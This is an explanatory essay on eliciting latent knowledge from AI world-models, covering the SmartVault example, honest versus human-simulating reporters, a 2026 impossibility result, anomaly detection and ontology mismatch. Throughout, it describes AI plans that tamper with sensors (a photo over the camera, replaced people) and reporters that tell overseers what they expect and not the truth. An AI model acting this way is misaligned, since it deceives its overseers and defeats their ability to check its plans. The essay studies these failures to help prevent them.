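# Whether honest access to an AI's world-model lets people judge unfamiliar futures

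## What honest access to an AI's world-model would and would not provide

Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of training an AI system to report what it knows, including facts that its overseers cannot check. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) set out the problem in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which works on the theory of AI alignment. This knowledge is in the AI's world-model, its internal representation of how the world is and what would follow from an action. An AI that plans with a good world-model may work out many things about the future that would never appear on the screens people look at.

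Even if an AI honestly answered every question about a predicted future, people would still have to decide whether that future is good. This is easy for some futures once people know the facts. But a future may also contain things for which people have no concepts or relevant experience, and it is much less clear how far honest answers would help them judge it. Part of the difficulty is that "honest access to a world-model" can mean several different things, and distinguishing them requires some technical background.

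### The SmartVault

The standard example is a toy security system called the SmartVault, which holds a diamond. An AI runs the vault's many sensors and actuators, which a person could not operate well enough to stop a skilled thief. The owner watches through a camera. The AI's core is a predictor, a learned model that takes the camera feed so far and a possible sequence of actions, and forecasts what the camera will show if the vault carries out those actions. People rate the forecast videos. Another model learns to imitate their ratings, and the AI searches for action sequences whose forecast videos would get good ratings.

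Some of the plans that rate well stop the thief. Others let the thief leave with the diamond and put something that looks like it in front of the camera. In Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (2022), a lay account of the problem, the thief tapes a photograph over the lens. Both kinds of plan produce the same forecast video, so they get the same rating. This can happen even if the AI isn't treacherous. The search selects plans for how good they look, so if the photograph is easier to arrange than the arrest, it may well select a plan that uses the photograph.

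More cameras would help for a while, but Christiano and colleagues do not want to depend on them. This is partly because a sophisticated enough plan could defeat any given set of sensors, and partly because a world where people keep buying sensors to protect the diamond from the AI guarding it seems unstable to them.

ARC's hope rests on the predictor, which correctly forecast a picture of a diamond. It could hardly have done so without representing, somewhere in its computation, the thing in front of the lens. In that sense it "knows" about the tampering. ARC has no formal definition of knowledge, only informal tests: the fact has observable effects, some feature of the AI's computation tracks the fact, and that feature is part of why the AI predicts well. *Two challenges for ELK*, an Alignment Forum post, points out that a model's beliefs are hard to tell apart from its other representations.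 The informal tests don't remove that difficulty, but they seem good enough for something as crude as a missing diamond.

So the designers add a reporter, a second output branch that shares the predictor's computation, and train it to answer questions in ordinary language. The owner asks whether the diamond is still on the pedestal. If the honest answer is "no", she can reject the plan without understanding how the tampering would have worked.

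### Two reporters that training cannot tell apart

The obvious way to train a reporter is to use only questions that people can answer with confidence. Developers have a weak AI run the vault so that people can follow everything it does. Those people label what happened, and the developers train the reporter to match the labels. They hope it will still answer correctly when a stronger AI makes plans that nobody can follow.

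Two different reporters would get a perfect score in that training. The direct translator puts what the predictor has worked out into human terms. The human simulator works out what a person would conclude from the video and the actions, and gives that as its answer. When the photograph is over the lens, the direct translator answers that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator answers that it is safe.

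The direct translator and the human simulator reach their answers differently. A person's ontology, the set of things and categories they use to describe the world, has an entry for the diamond's location, with values such as "in the vault" or "in a robber's bag". The predictor's ontology may have no such entry and might instead record what is at each point in space. The direct translator goes through the points, finds the diamond and picks the matching human value. The human simulator ignores these records and runs a copy of human reasoning on the forecast video. In *ARC's first technical report*, a short announcement, the Alignment Research Center named translating from the AI's picture of the world to a person's as the core difficulty.

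Errors in the labels make the problem worse, because the simulator copies them and so scores higher than the translator. Even with flawless labels the two score equally, and much of the 2021 report consists of attempts to break this tie. Christiano and colleagues present these attempts as a game in which a "builder" proposes a training method and a "breaker" looks for one conceivable situation in which it fails.

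The builder might have a person secretly devise a trick that would fool anyone watching, and then label the case herself. This catches a reporter that imitates the watcher, but not one that reasons as well as anyone could within human concepts, because that reporter will think of the trick too. It will still miss an attack that exploits a fact about transistors no human knows. The builder can then use AI assistants to teach people more science. The breaker replies that teaching people everything the predictor has learned might take far more computation than training the predictor did.

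The builder can also penalise complexity, which favours the translator over the simulator when the predictor is small. The translator needs only a sort of dictionary between two ontologies, which at that scale is simpler than the whole model of human reasoning the simulator has to contain. But the dictionary gets longer as the predictor's world-model gets larger and stranger, while the model of human reasoning stays the same size. Past some point, the penalty favours the simulator.

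Christiano and colleagues want a worst-case solution, meaning a training method that yields honest answers however training happens to shape the AI's internal workings. One conceivable failure is therefore enough to rule out a proposal. They argue that this severe standard is needed because a method that works for AI systems at about human level could break down soon afterwards and leave no time to find another. None of the methods in their report met the standard, and Christiano put the chance that any method could at perhaps 50 per cent.

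### What "full access" might mean

Even a worst-case solution would give people only the kind of access that it solves for, and there are three kinds worth keeping apart.

The 2021 report aims at narrow elicitation, which means getting honest answers to questions that people already understand and that have an unambiguous answer. Examples are "Is the diamond in the room?" and "Is that a real person on the camera, or an actor?" An honest reporter could answer the second by tracing how the image was produced. Narrow elicitation does not require the AI to explain new concepts, and Christiano and colleagues accept that important events may happen that people have no way even to ask about.

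With narrow answers alone, people mostly could not judge an unfamiliar future. They could find out whether the things they already care about survive in it, which would let them rule out a great many bad futures, but they could not evaluate the rest of it. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge this limit. They consider the natural question to ask an AI, "How good are the consequences of action A?", to be far outside narrow elicitation. They also think judging the very long run would require facts that narrow answers cannot convey and ideas that people do not yet have. They still think narrow answers may be enough to deploy powerful AI safely, because an AI that keeps people safe can leave the hard questions to their future selves.

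Ambitious elicitation would go further, with the AI also explaining unfamiliar concepts honestly, flagging influences that people would reject if they understood them, or saying how good an outcome is. Whether people could then judge an unfamiliar future depends on which of these the AI does. An explanation helps people judge for themselves, but a verdict makes the judgment for them. A verdict also raises a problem that facts about diamonds do not. An honest verdict reports the AI's belief that a future is good, and that belief depends on some standard of what is good. People who accept the verdict also accept that standard, even if nobody chose it.

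The remaining possibility is that people understand the whole model directly, without asking it questions. Christiano and colleagues consider this for a case where the world-model that predicts best no longer contains familiar entries like "diamond" and "robber". People could then use the model to label only the raw video, but they could still examine the model itself. The report compares this to aliens giving us the code that runs our universe, along with enough computing power to run it and a renderer to turn it into pictures. Humanity might have needed tens of thousands of years to discover those rules unaided, but people who could watch the code run might match its parts to chairs and neighbours in "a mere few years". Nobody expects to have time for this in practice, but it is a reason to think that a correct translation exists and that people could recognise it.

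People who understood a model in this way would have every fact and concept in it. They would know which futures to want only if understanding a thing is enough to know what it is worth. Training shapes a world-model to predict, and the model will certainly cover what people will praise and regret, since these are events like any others, but prediction does not require it to represent what deserves praise.

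### Where the problem stands in 2026

In 2021, Christiano and colleagues hoped that a year's work would take them well towards solving ELK, or at least show them why it was so difficult. Nearly five years later, it is still unsolved, and the clearest recent result is negative. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) formalizes the choice between the two reporters and proves that a large class of training methods cannot guarantee the honest one.

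They describe the AI's environment as a causal influence diagram, a graph of variables in which arrows stand for causes, with extra nodes for the AI's decision and for the reward it gets in training. A question names a variable Y, and the AI's answer D gives a value for it. Write *o* for everything the AI observes when it answers. The answer *y* is honest if the AI's own model of the world, A, ranks it at least as probable as every alternative *y′*:

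Pr_A(Y = *y* | *o*) ≥ Pr_A(Y = *y′* | *o*)

An answer is honest in this sense if it matches what the AI believes, so it can still be false. Similarly, a football referee who relies on linesmen who are right 99 per cent of the time will sometimes make an honest call that is wrong. Friedl and colleagues show that, for a capable enough AI with enough information, the honest answers and the true answers are the same. This is encouraging because trainers can reward true answers more easily than answers that match the AI's beliefs.

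The problem comes from the evaluator who assigns the rewards. Let E be the evaluator's best guess about Y. In training, an AI might learn to give the most probable value of Y, or it might learn to match E. If the evaluator never errs in training, the same answers serve both goals, and no score can separate them. An AI that always tries to match E would then have a perfect training record, but in any situation outside training where the evaluator would be wrong, it would give the evaluator's wrong answer despite having a better estimate. A training method is indifferent between capable agents if, for all its developers know, it might produce any agent that performs optimally in training. Such a method may produce this AI.

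Friedl and colleagues illustrate the point with an AI that learns to judge whether computer code is correct. An engineer labels all the training examples correctly. The AI may have learned to spot correct code or to predict what the engineer would write on the label. The difference shows only when the AI judges code with a flaw too subtle for the engineer to notice.

A companion theorem strengthens the claim that an agent that performs optimally may be a simulator of the evaluator. If the evaluator makes mistakes in training, in a pattern that the AI can learn, then every such agent must be one.

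The paper's title is stronger than its theorem. The main result is about what training may produce, and it gives no probabilities. It depends mostly on the premise of indifference, which is that training could return any agent with a perfect record. Given that premise, and given that the simulator has a perfect record, there is little left to prove. Real training has biases, including a tendency to find simple solutions first, and these might happen to favour honesty. That would be luck, though, and the complexity penalty in the 2021 report shows how the biases could come to work against honesty as models grow. Christiano and colleagues had already written that using information beyond a reporter's behaviour "seems necessary", and the theorem makes that opinion precise.

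The other assumptions make honest reporting easier. The AI and its developers divide the world into the same variables, each question is unambiguously about the value of one variable, and the AI is never mistaken about what it observes. These assumptions exclude the mismatch between ontologies that ARC thought central, so the guarantee fails even when nothing needs translating. The theorem does not cover training that uses information from inside the AI, for example by having interpretability tools (methods for reading a network's internal states) supply part of the feedback. Friedl and colleagues suggest both this kind of training and the problem of mismatched ontologies as topics for further work.

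As of early October 2026, a direct published reply to the theorem is hard to find, but two other papers from the same summer are relevant to it. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes a different way to train the predictor. Its training data separate observations from claims. A sentence X in a book is recorded as "this author wrote X", and the predictor must separately estimate whether X is true to explain why the author wrote it. A user can then ask whether X is true instead of what people would say about it. The predictor must also state in words the intermediate claims it relies on, and training penalises it when its probabilities for those claims are inconsistent.

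Bengio and colleagues offer this as a partial answer to ELK. They concede that the problem is "not fully resolved", because the network might hold beliefs that are never expressed in words, but they say their safety argument doesn't need a full solution. It is unclear whether the design escapes the theorem, especially since Friedl and colleagues say their results cover non-agentic systems of this type, and Francis Rhys Ward is an author of both papers. It would escape if requiring consistency made training more likely to produce the honest predictor than the simulator. Christiano and colleagues considered consistency checks on a reporter in 2021. They suspected that a bad reporter could learn to pass them, but called their argument for this "very far from watertight".

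Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, proposed a more practical approach to models that imitate their evaluator. They told the model in each training example how good the evaluator was, then asked it after training to answer for an ideal one. They tested this on one-digit sums, with rewards that favoured agreeing with a user's answer even when it was wrong. Without the descriptions, the trained model accepted wrong answers 47.9 per cent of the time. With them, the rate averaged 21.6 per cent across nine training runs, but the model learned to follow the descriptions in only six.

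In their other experiment, they trained a model only on politically slanted writing, labelled by slant, and then asked it for unbiased text. Its score for even-handedness rose from 49.8 to 64.8 per cent, well below the 82.0 per cent the same model scored before it was trained on slanted text. These are small tests, and the experimenters already knew the right sums. In the case that worries ARC, nobody knows the right answers, so nobody could check whether the model's idea of an ideal evaluator was correct.

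### Knowing what will happen and judging it

This section assumes throughout that ELK has been solved. The reporter is a direct translator, and its factual answers are honest no matter how clever the plan is.

The SmartVault example makes it easy to overlook how much honest access leaves undone, because its owner needs only one fact from the reporter to make her judgment. She has already decided that she does not want her diamond stolen, whereas most decisions are not so nearly complete.

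Suppose a brother and sister have to decide whether their father, who is eighty-four and has started to fall, should move to a care home. An honest predictor tells them that in the home he will fall about once a year instead of once a month, and will probably live two years longer. It also tells them that he will lose his garden, see the neighbour he has known for forty years only at Christmas, and have dull afternoons. If they ask him in the spring, he will say he would rather have stayed in his house. Both siblings believe all of this, but the sister still thinks he should go and the brother thinks he should not.

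More answers might bring them closer. Perhaps the brother had feared that the staff would be unkind, and the predictor truthfully tells him that they will be patient. Part of his opposition was an evaluation error, a gap between how good he judged the outcome to be and how good it is by his own standard. Honest answers are the right way to correct such an error when it comes from a missing fact, as his did. But people can also make evaluation errors by poorly judging facts they already have. Perhaps the sister gives the falls too much weight because she was the one who found him on the kitchen floor. Hearing the figures again will not help her, because she already knows them.

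The brother and sister could also ask the AI whether moving their father would be good. Bengio and colleagues' predictor would record contested moral claims as facts about who asserted what, and they write that it "has no guarantee of convergence to the moral truth". It could report what nurses and clergymen say about cases like their father's.

Even when all the factual answers are honest, people still have to judge what is good or bad. Here they have to weigh two more years of life against a garden, a neighbour and a man's own wishes. That is hard even for two people who know what a garden is and have sat through dull afternoons themselves. In an unfamiliar future, they might not have even that kind of experience to draw on.

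## Replaced people and faked scenes: futures that factual questions can settle

The brother and sister agreed on every fact about their father but not on what to do. Many bad futures are much easier to judge, because anyone who learned what was really happening in them would reject them at once. Narrow elicitation is most useful for these futures.

Suppose an AI proposes a plan, and the forecast video shows a town a year from now. Children walk to school and a woman waters her window box. Christiano and colleagues point out that a person watching such a video already has a causal story in mind. The AI met people's needs and kept them safe, so they carried on with ordinary lives, and working cameras recorded them. But other stories could produce the same video:

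- The footage does not come from the camera, or the camera's light detectors have failed.
- The camera works, but it is pointing at a moving picture of people.
- The camera is filming solid figures, but they are automata that someone built to look human.
- The figures are human, but they are actors whom someone has trained or forced to look happy.
- They are the town's original people, but tiny computers now control some of their neurons.

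The early cases involve faked camera images, while the later ones involve changes inside people, which are much harder to see. More sensors would not help much with the last few cases. In a later post, the Alignment Research Center imagines tiny machines that have replaced everything in a room with copies that match only on the outside. If someone breaks an egg, the machines make the sound of the shell cracking and quickly produce a yolk. Mark Xu, who co-wrote the 2021 report, told AXRP (2023), a podcast about AI risk, that an AI might even kill everyone without it showing up in any sensor reading.

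### Asking why the scene looks normal

Christiano and colleagues would therefore have the overseer, the person who approves or rejects the AI's plans, ask about causes. For example, the overseer might ask why the woman at the window box on Tuesday looks just like the woman who was there on Monday. The ordinary answer is that she is the same woman, and people do not change much overnight. Another possibility is that someone kidnapped her on Monday night and left a double. If so, an honest reporter cannot give the ordinary answer. The overseer can ask the same kind of question about the footage, the camera and the woman's smile, and reject the plan if any answer differs from the ordinary explanation.

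This works because a fake takes extra effort. Nobody has to do anything to make the woman on Tuesday look like the woman on Monday. But a moving picture in her place could show almost anything, and it shows her watering geraniums only because someone made it do so. Similarly, the computers in her neurons could make her do far stranger things than she would ever do by herself, so if she behaves normally, someone is operating them to imitate her.

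As with the stolen diamond, the overseer does not need to know how any of this was done. Christiano and colleagues would even accept an honest reporter that said the resemblance "just happened by chance", or that something beyond human understanding had caused it. Either answer rules out the ordinary explanation for the resemblance, which is enough for the overseer to reject the plan.

The overseer also needs only to know the ordinary story well enough to recognise when it is false. She does not need a list of possible frauds, which would go out of date with each new invention.

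### Strawberries, chairs and ships

Christiano and colleagues avoid questions like whether the figure at the window is really a woman, even though these may seem simpler. They explain why using the example of an AI that has to make a strawberry from scratch and put it on a plate. The question "Is that really a strawberry?" may have no clear answer, because nobody has settled which arrangements of atoms count as strawberries. Christiano and colleagues do not expect an honest reporter to settle it either.

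They ask instead why the thing on the plate looks like a strawberry. If someone picked it from a strawberry plant, that explains it. But the AI might have built the plant too, so they next ask why the plant looks like a strawberry plant. The ordinary answer is that it grew from a seed, which came from an earlier plant. What counts as a plant or a seed may be unclear at any of these steps, but an ordinary history eventually leads back to a plant that was growing before the AI did anything unusual and was undoubtedly a strawberry plant. The history of a manufactured strawberry leads back to a point where the best explanation people could understand is that the atoms came together by chance.

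The overseer can trace the woman at the window back in the same way, from Tuesday to Monday and so on to a day before anyone switched the AI on, without needing a definition of a person.

A chair raises the same difficulty about identity over time. The AI may describe the world as constantly changing physical fields and not use the idea of a lasting object. It should still answer yes when asked whether this is the chair someone sat on a minute ago, because people explain why the chair at 7.06 looks like the chair at 7.05 by saying "it's the same chair". If someone had swapped in a matching chair during that minute, it would be plainly false to say that the chair looks the same because nothing has happened to it.

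That answer would be just as false if someone had replaced the chair one tiny piece at a time during the minute. People might argue about whether it was still the same chair, as philosophers have about the ship of Theseus, all of whose planks were replaced one by one. Christiano and colleagues don't need to settle that argument, because an honest reporter can say that the ship still looks like itself because the people repairing it tended to choose similar parts, whether or not it is the same ship.

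Charlie Steiner, commenting on the Alignment Research Center's announcement of the 2021 report, worried that what counts as "the same diamond" depends on how people model the world, so an AI under enough pressure might find cases where their model goes wrong. Asking about causes reduces this problem, but people still decide which causes are ordinary. In a comment on the same page, Christiano said he wanted the reporter to convey that the diamond is sitting there and "nothing weird happened to it". That description is clear enough for a one-minute swap, but less clear when someone replaces a diamond's atoms one by one over many years, which the 2021 report treats as a borderline case.

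The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, a follow-up from 2022, suggests testing causes by looking inside the predictor. Developers would find the mechanism that makes it forecast a safe-looking diamond in ordinary cases, then check whether the same mechanism is at work in a new case. This might catch even a thief who leaves an atom-for-atom replica. A diamond normally keeps its structure because small disturbances cannot shift its atoms. The theft was a large disturbance, and the structure is still there only because the thief rebuilt it.

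This kind of test has had mixed results so far. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (2025) describes experiments on models that had learned both normal and abnormal behaviour. The experimenters trained detectors on easy, correctly labelled examples and tried them on harder ones. Some worked very well, especially on arithmetic, but the results varied a lot between models and tasks. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), a review of the wider field, notes that one leading type of current tool can show which features are active inside a network but not which mechanisms are. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) proposes starting from a trusted set of examples on which the model behaves normally, then flagging outputs that those examples do not account for. It does this with influence functions, which estimate how far two examples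 depend on the same parts of a model. None of these methods requires anyone to understand the abnormal mechanism, but someone still has to choose the examples that count as normal.

### Machines whose effects look random

Asking about causes also has a limit that better tools would not remove. In an example from Christiano and colleagues, Alice asks Bob for a random number between 1 and 10, and he says "7" because tiny machines in his brain nudged a neuron to make him say it. The reporter may still attribute his answer to randomness, and Christiano and colleagues do not count this as a failure. People never had a better explanation of why someone picks 7, since they know as little about the detailed chemistry of neurons as about the chemistry of the machines.

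Alice then asks for the capital of France, and Bob says "Paris". This time people can explain his answer by saying that he learned it and is answering honestly. But if someone has replaced that part of his brain with a machine that works out the answer and makes him say it, the reporter would be plainly wrong to say that he learned it at school.

The answer "by chance" therefore signals a problem only when people expected a different explanation. If a face looks the same two days running by chance, something is wrong, because people know why faces normally stay the same. The same answer about Bob's 7 is no cause for concern, since people expected the 7 to be due to chance. This means the test can protect only the parts of life that people can already explain.

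That leaves a lot unprotected. Many events in a person's life look like chance to them, such as which seat is free on a train or which of two letters they open first. Someone who controlled enough of these small events might change the course of that person's life, and narrow answers might not reveal this. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that narrow elicitation cannot separate noise from "a clever plan that works for reasons you don't understand", and they hope to deal with such plans another way.

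### Ordinary causes and bad outcomes

If the town passes the test, the overseer can believe the video, but she still has to decide whether she likes what it shows. A town can pass and still have tuberculosis, crop failures and unhappy marriages, because these all have ordinary causes. Christiano and colleagues allow for this by applying the test to futures that already look good.

But a scene can look good for ordinary reasons and still mislead. A family may smile for a Christmas photograph an hour after a terrible row. Nobody would call them coerced actors, since people often put on a cheerful face for the camera. The overseer could ask whether they are happy, and an honest reporter would tell her if there were a clear answer, but for many families there isn't one.

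The further a future is from the present, the less an ordinary history tells her about whether it is good. If next year's town looks like this year's and has the same causes behind it, she can judge it about as well as she judges the town she lives in. The method may only need to let her judge near futures like this one. In the comments on the announcement, Xu described the aim as giving people "a locally understandable environment in which to deliberate".

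### A cure that looks like a fake

Rejecting every plan with an abnormal history also means rejecting some good ones. Suppose a man has motor neurone disease, which destroys the nerve cells that control the muscles and usually kills within a few years. The AI's forecast shows him dancing at his daughter's wedding two years after his diagnosis. When the overseer asks why he can dance, the AI truthfully answers that tiny machines have taken over the work of his dead nerve cells, in a way that nobody can explain to her. She could get much the same answer if the dancer were a puppet with his face. But if she rejects the plan because its history is abnormal, the man dies of his disease.

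The Alignment Research Center encountered a version of this problem in its 2022 follow-up. A diamond can look safe because nobody tried to steal it, because the AI stopped a thief with a clever defence, or because someone tampered with the sensors. If the training examples contain no attempted thefts, the test may flag the clever defence along with the tampering.

A simplified form of the proposed method shows why. Suppose there are *N* separate reasons why the diamond might look safe, with probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ in the training data. The developers do not know which of them are bad, but they have prepared the data carefully and believe that the bad ones together have a probability of no more than a small number ε. A set of reasons S could then be the full list of good ones if it accounts for nearly all the safe-looking cases:

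(sum of *p*ₖ over S) ≥ (1 − ε) × (*p*₁ + *p*₂ + … + *p*ₙ)

For each new case, the method checks every such set and uses the one that explains the case worst. If a reason is rare enough in the training data, at least one set will leave it out, and the method will treat it as possible tampering. Harmless reasons can be that rare too, and a new cure would not be in the data at all.

The follow-up's main proposed fix is to compare several sensors. Suppose the vault has a camera and a pressure plate under the diamond. In the clever defence, both give normal readings because the diamond is safe, whereas in the tampering the thief has to fake each reading. A test based on where the causes of the two readings meet could accept a new kind of defence and still catch the thief. The Alignment Research Center thought this plausible but mostly set it aside until it had a better theory of what counts as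 an explanation.

An overseer with an honest reporter could ask more questions. Christiano and colleagues write that even narrow answers can distinguish a happy video made after everyone has died from a future where "the humans are actually safe for reasons you don't understand". They would probably say that a strange answer about the cure should lead to further questions, such as whether the man is alive, whether he is the same man who received the diagnosis, and whether he got up to dance because he wanted to. At least one answer would be no if he were a puppet, but if the cure is real, every answer is yes for ordinary reasons, and only the link between his brain and his legs is strange.

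This reply seems mostly right. But the overseer still has to decide that machines may replace a man's nerves, though not his wishes. Most people would find that easy, but it is a judgment about what matters in a person, and she cannot get it from the reporter's answers. She also cannot be sure that the machines do nothing else, since their other effects might look like chance, as Bob's 7 did.

She might reasonably refuse the cure for now and leave the question to people who know more. For most people, refusing an unfamiliar technology this way would only mean a delay, but the man with motor neurone disease would probably die before anyone understood the machines well enough to approve them.

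## Miasma and viruses: human concepts that do not fit the AI's model

The overseer's questions about the cure, such as whether the man wanted to dance, had clear answers because the AI could find the things she asked about. People's concepts have not always fit the world this well. For centuries, European doctors blamed epidemics on miasma, a poisonous vapour they thought rose from filth and rotting matter. Christiano and colleagues imagine overseers who still believe in miasma and ask about it, while the AI's model of the world has viruses instead.

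### Which answers about miasma are honest

Ten people catch flu at a party, and the overseers ask the AI whether there was miasma in the room. Christiano and colleagues think the AI should answer yes, even though its model contains no poisonous vapour. Miasma is the only explanation these overseers have when people in one place fall ill together. Something real produces that pattern, and "miasma" is their word for it, even if they are wrong about what it is. If the AI said no, they would conclude that the room had nothing to do with the illness, and they might send more guests into it the next evening.

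Suppose instead that a poisoner gets hold of the guest list and poisons all ten people at home. The overseers see the same pattern and would probably blame miasma again, but this time the honest answer is no. Christiano and colleagues say the poisoner produces the same pattern only "by coincidence". An eleventh guest who was on the list but missed the party would have escaped the virus but not the poison. People who believe in miasma use the idea largely to decide which places to avoid, and avoiding this room would not have protected anyone from the poisoner.

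A human simulator would answer yes both times, because that is what the overseers would conclude. So some questions have right answers even when they rely on a badly mistaken concept, and an honest reporter is still better than a dishonest one.

Other questions about miasma have no right answer. Suppose the guests caught flu in a clean ballroom with no foul smell. The ballroom had miasma if the word means whatever makes people in a place ill, but not if it means a foul vapour. People also blamed marsh miasma for malaria, whose name comes from the Italian for "bad air", but mosquitoes carry the disease. If the overseers ask whether the miasma over the marsh is the same stuff as the miasma in the ballroom, nothing in the AI's model corresponds to their question.

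Christiano and colleagues would never count a case like this as a convincing failure of a training method, because people's model of miasma is not rich enough for unambiguous statements. They call working out the right answer "a philosophical rather than ML [machine learning] problem". That seems fair for judging training methods, but people who have to choose between futures may not be able to set the question aside. Edwin Chadwick, who led London's sanitary reforms in the late 1840s, believed that smells caused disease. Under his influence, officials flushed the city's cesspools into the Thames, where many Londoners got their drinking water. The houses smelled better, but cholera, which spreads through contaminated water, killed about 14,000 Londoners in 1848 and 1849.

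If Chadwick had asked an honest AI whether flushing the sewers would rid London of miasma, the AI could have defended either yes or no. He would have done better to ask how many people would die. That question doesn't depend on any theory of disease, and he could have asked it because he knew he wanted to get rid of miasma to save lives.

### A map from the new model to the old one

The problem is more serious if developers have already built the faulty concept into an AI's goal. Peter de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, studied agents with a utility function, which scores how desirable each state of the world is. Developers can write such a function by hand only for a model they understand. If the agent later adopts a better model, the function assigns no values to the new model's states. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis. In one example,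 an agent has to keep part of a room at a certain temperature, which its developers defined by the movement of atoms. The agent then learns quantum physics, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects.

Developers could avoid the crisis by defining the goal in terms of sensor readings, since these stay the same when the agent's theory changes. De Blanc rejects this because developers care about the outside world, and the agent might tamper with the readings, as in the SmartVault.

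He proposes translating the goal instead. His old model, O₀, and his new one, O₁, each have a finite number of hidden states. For each action *x*, a matrix T*ˣ* gives the probability of moving from one state to another, and a matrix A gives the probability of each sensor reading in each state. He looks for a map φ that assigns every new state *s* a probability distribution over the old states *o*. The new state's utility is then an average of the old utilities U:

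U₁(*s*) = sum over *o* of φ(*o* | *s*) × U(*o*)

De Blanc chooses φ using the fact that both models describe the same world and so should resemble each other. He adds a second map, ψ, from old states to new ones, and tries to make each model able to simulate the other. For example, translating the current state from the new model into the old one, applying an action there and translating the result back should give nearly the same prediction as applying the action in the new model. The two models should also predict similar sensor readings.

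He measures closeness with the Kullback–Leibler divergence D, a standard measure of how badly one probability distribution approximates another, and chooses φ and ψ to make this total as small as possible:

sum over *x* of [D(T₁*ˣ* ‖ ψT₀*ˣ*φ) + D(T₀*ˣ* ‖ φT₁*ˣ*ψ)] + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁ψ)

The last two terms follow de Blanc's description in words, because his printed formula has an extra map in each and the matrix sizes do not match.

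De Blanc tested the method on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four squares and wants to stand at the right-hand end. The agent can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then learns that the corridor has five squares. His program started from random mappings between the two corridors and improved them step by step. Its runs settled on several different answers, but the best of ten matched each end of the new corridor to the same end of the old one and split the new middle square almost evenly between the two old middle squares. The agent should therefore still go to the right-hand end, as most people would expect.

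The corridor is an easy case because the agent can see the only square it cares about in both models. Miasma is harder. Suppose the old model has two kinds of room, foul and clean, and the developers value them at 0 and 100. The new model has three kinds:

| Kind of room | Chance of a smell | Chance that visitors fall ill | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model: foul | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Old model: clean | 0.1 | 0.1 | 100 |
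| New model: dirty and infected | 0.9 | 0.9 | ? |
| New model: scrubbed but infected | 0.1 | 0.9 | ? |
| New model: scrubbed and not infected | 0.1 | 0.1 | ? |

For simplicity, we use only the term that compares the new model's sensor readings with the translated old ones, D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ). We score smell and illness separately, with weight *w* on smell and 1 − *w* on illness. The dirty, infected room matches the old foul room exactly, so its utility is 0. The scrubbed room without infection matches the old clean room, so its utility is 100.

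The scrubbed but infected room matches neither. Let *p* be the probability that φ assigns to "foul" for this room. The translated model then predicts both smell and illness with probability 0.9*p* + 0.1(1 − *p*), which is 0.1 + 0.8*p*. The true probabilities are 0.1 for smell and 0.9 for illness. The weighted divergence is smallest when the prediction equals the weighted average of the two:

0.1 + 0.8*p* = 0.1*w* + 0.9(1 − *w*), so *p* = 1 − *w*

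The infected room's utility is therefore 100*w*, so the map's result for this room depends only on the weight someone chose. If only smell counts, the room is worth 100, as much as a safe one. If only illness counts, it is worth 0, and with equal weights it is worth 50.

De Blanc's full criterion also compares how states change after each action, which might favour one answer. But he weights all its terms equally, which is also a choice. Someone who wanted clean rooms to stay well would set *w* to 0. The agent cannot learn this from the utility function, which records only that clean rooms are better than foul ones, not why. De Blanc also requires the map to depend only on the structure of the two models, so the developers' reasons cannot affect it.

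He calls the method "ad-hoc", says it would take too much computation for large models, and hopes others will find better ones. He also suggests studying how people reinterpret their values when their picture of the world changes.

### Valuing things in one's own model

John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, described a more general problem in a 2020 post, *The Pointers Problem*. He argued that human values depend on latent variables in people's models of the world, which are things people infer rather than observe directly.

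A mother whose son is at sea wants him to be safe. Her wish is about someone in her own picture of the world. It isn't about what she observes, because regular letters in his handwriting would not satisfy her if someone else were writing them. It also isn't about the positions of all the particles in the South Atlantic, because she has never thought about them and could not tell which arrangements include a living sailor.

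To help her, an AI has to find what "my son" and "safe" correspond to in its own model. Wentworth asks which functions of which variables in the world, or in another model, correspond to the latent variables in hers, if any do. For a sailor, this task seems much the same as finding the diamond, so an honest reporter would solve much of it.

The words "if any" are harder to deal with. Many people have cared whether the ghosts of their ancestors were at peace. If there are no ghosts, even a perfect translator has nothing to find. An AI might make sure the family performs the proper rites, or try to comfort the living. Both might be kind, but choosing between them means deciding what the family really cared about, which they may never have asked themselves.

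Wentworth has some hope that gaps like this are uncommon. His natural abstraction hypothesis is that the physical world lends itself to certain summaries, so many kinds of mind would arrive at the same high-level concepts. In a 2022 interview (AXRP, episode 15), he discussed both the hypothesis and human abstractions that are not natural in this sense. If he is right, a powerful AI will probably have something like our concepts of a tree or a sailor. But people can also spend centuries using a concept that a better model would not contain, as they did with miasma.

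### Many translations make the same answers true

A logician might object that even when a good translation exists, training may not find it. Suppose developers have labelled thousands of answers about the vault and train a reporter to make them all come out true. The reporter needs a dictionary that connects words such as "diamond" to parts of the predictor's network, but many dictionaries would make the same answers true. In 1929, Kurt Gödel proved that any consistent set of sentences in first-order logic, the standard formal language of mathematics, has an interpretation that makes every sentence true. Logicians have methods for constructing such interpretations, and a large network has many parts from which to build them.

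Some wrong dictionaries depend on accidents in the training data. For example, if a lamp above the pedestal always happened to go out when the diamond was missing, "diamond" could refer to the lamp and every labelled answer would still be true. A more troubling reporter would predict what the labeller would say and then build a new dictionary that makes it true. It would give the answers people expect, as the human simulator does, but each answer would be true under the reporter's own dictionary. Friedl and colleagues' assumption of shared variables rules this out.

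More varied examples would help rule out wrong dictionaries. They would soon expose one that matches "diamond" to the lamp, since someone could take the diamond and leave the light on. A penalty on complexity would count against a reporter that builds a new dictionary for each question, but with a large predictor it could also count against the honest dictionary.

Developers could also intervene in the network. If they change the part that supposedly represents the diamond, the predicted picture should show an empty pedestal, and the pressure plate reading should drop. Changing the part that represents the lamp would only make the picture darker. De Blanc's comparison of how states change after an action relies on a similar idea.

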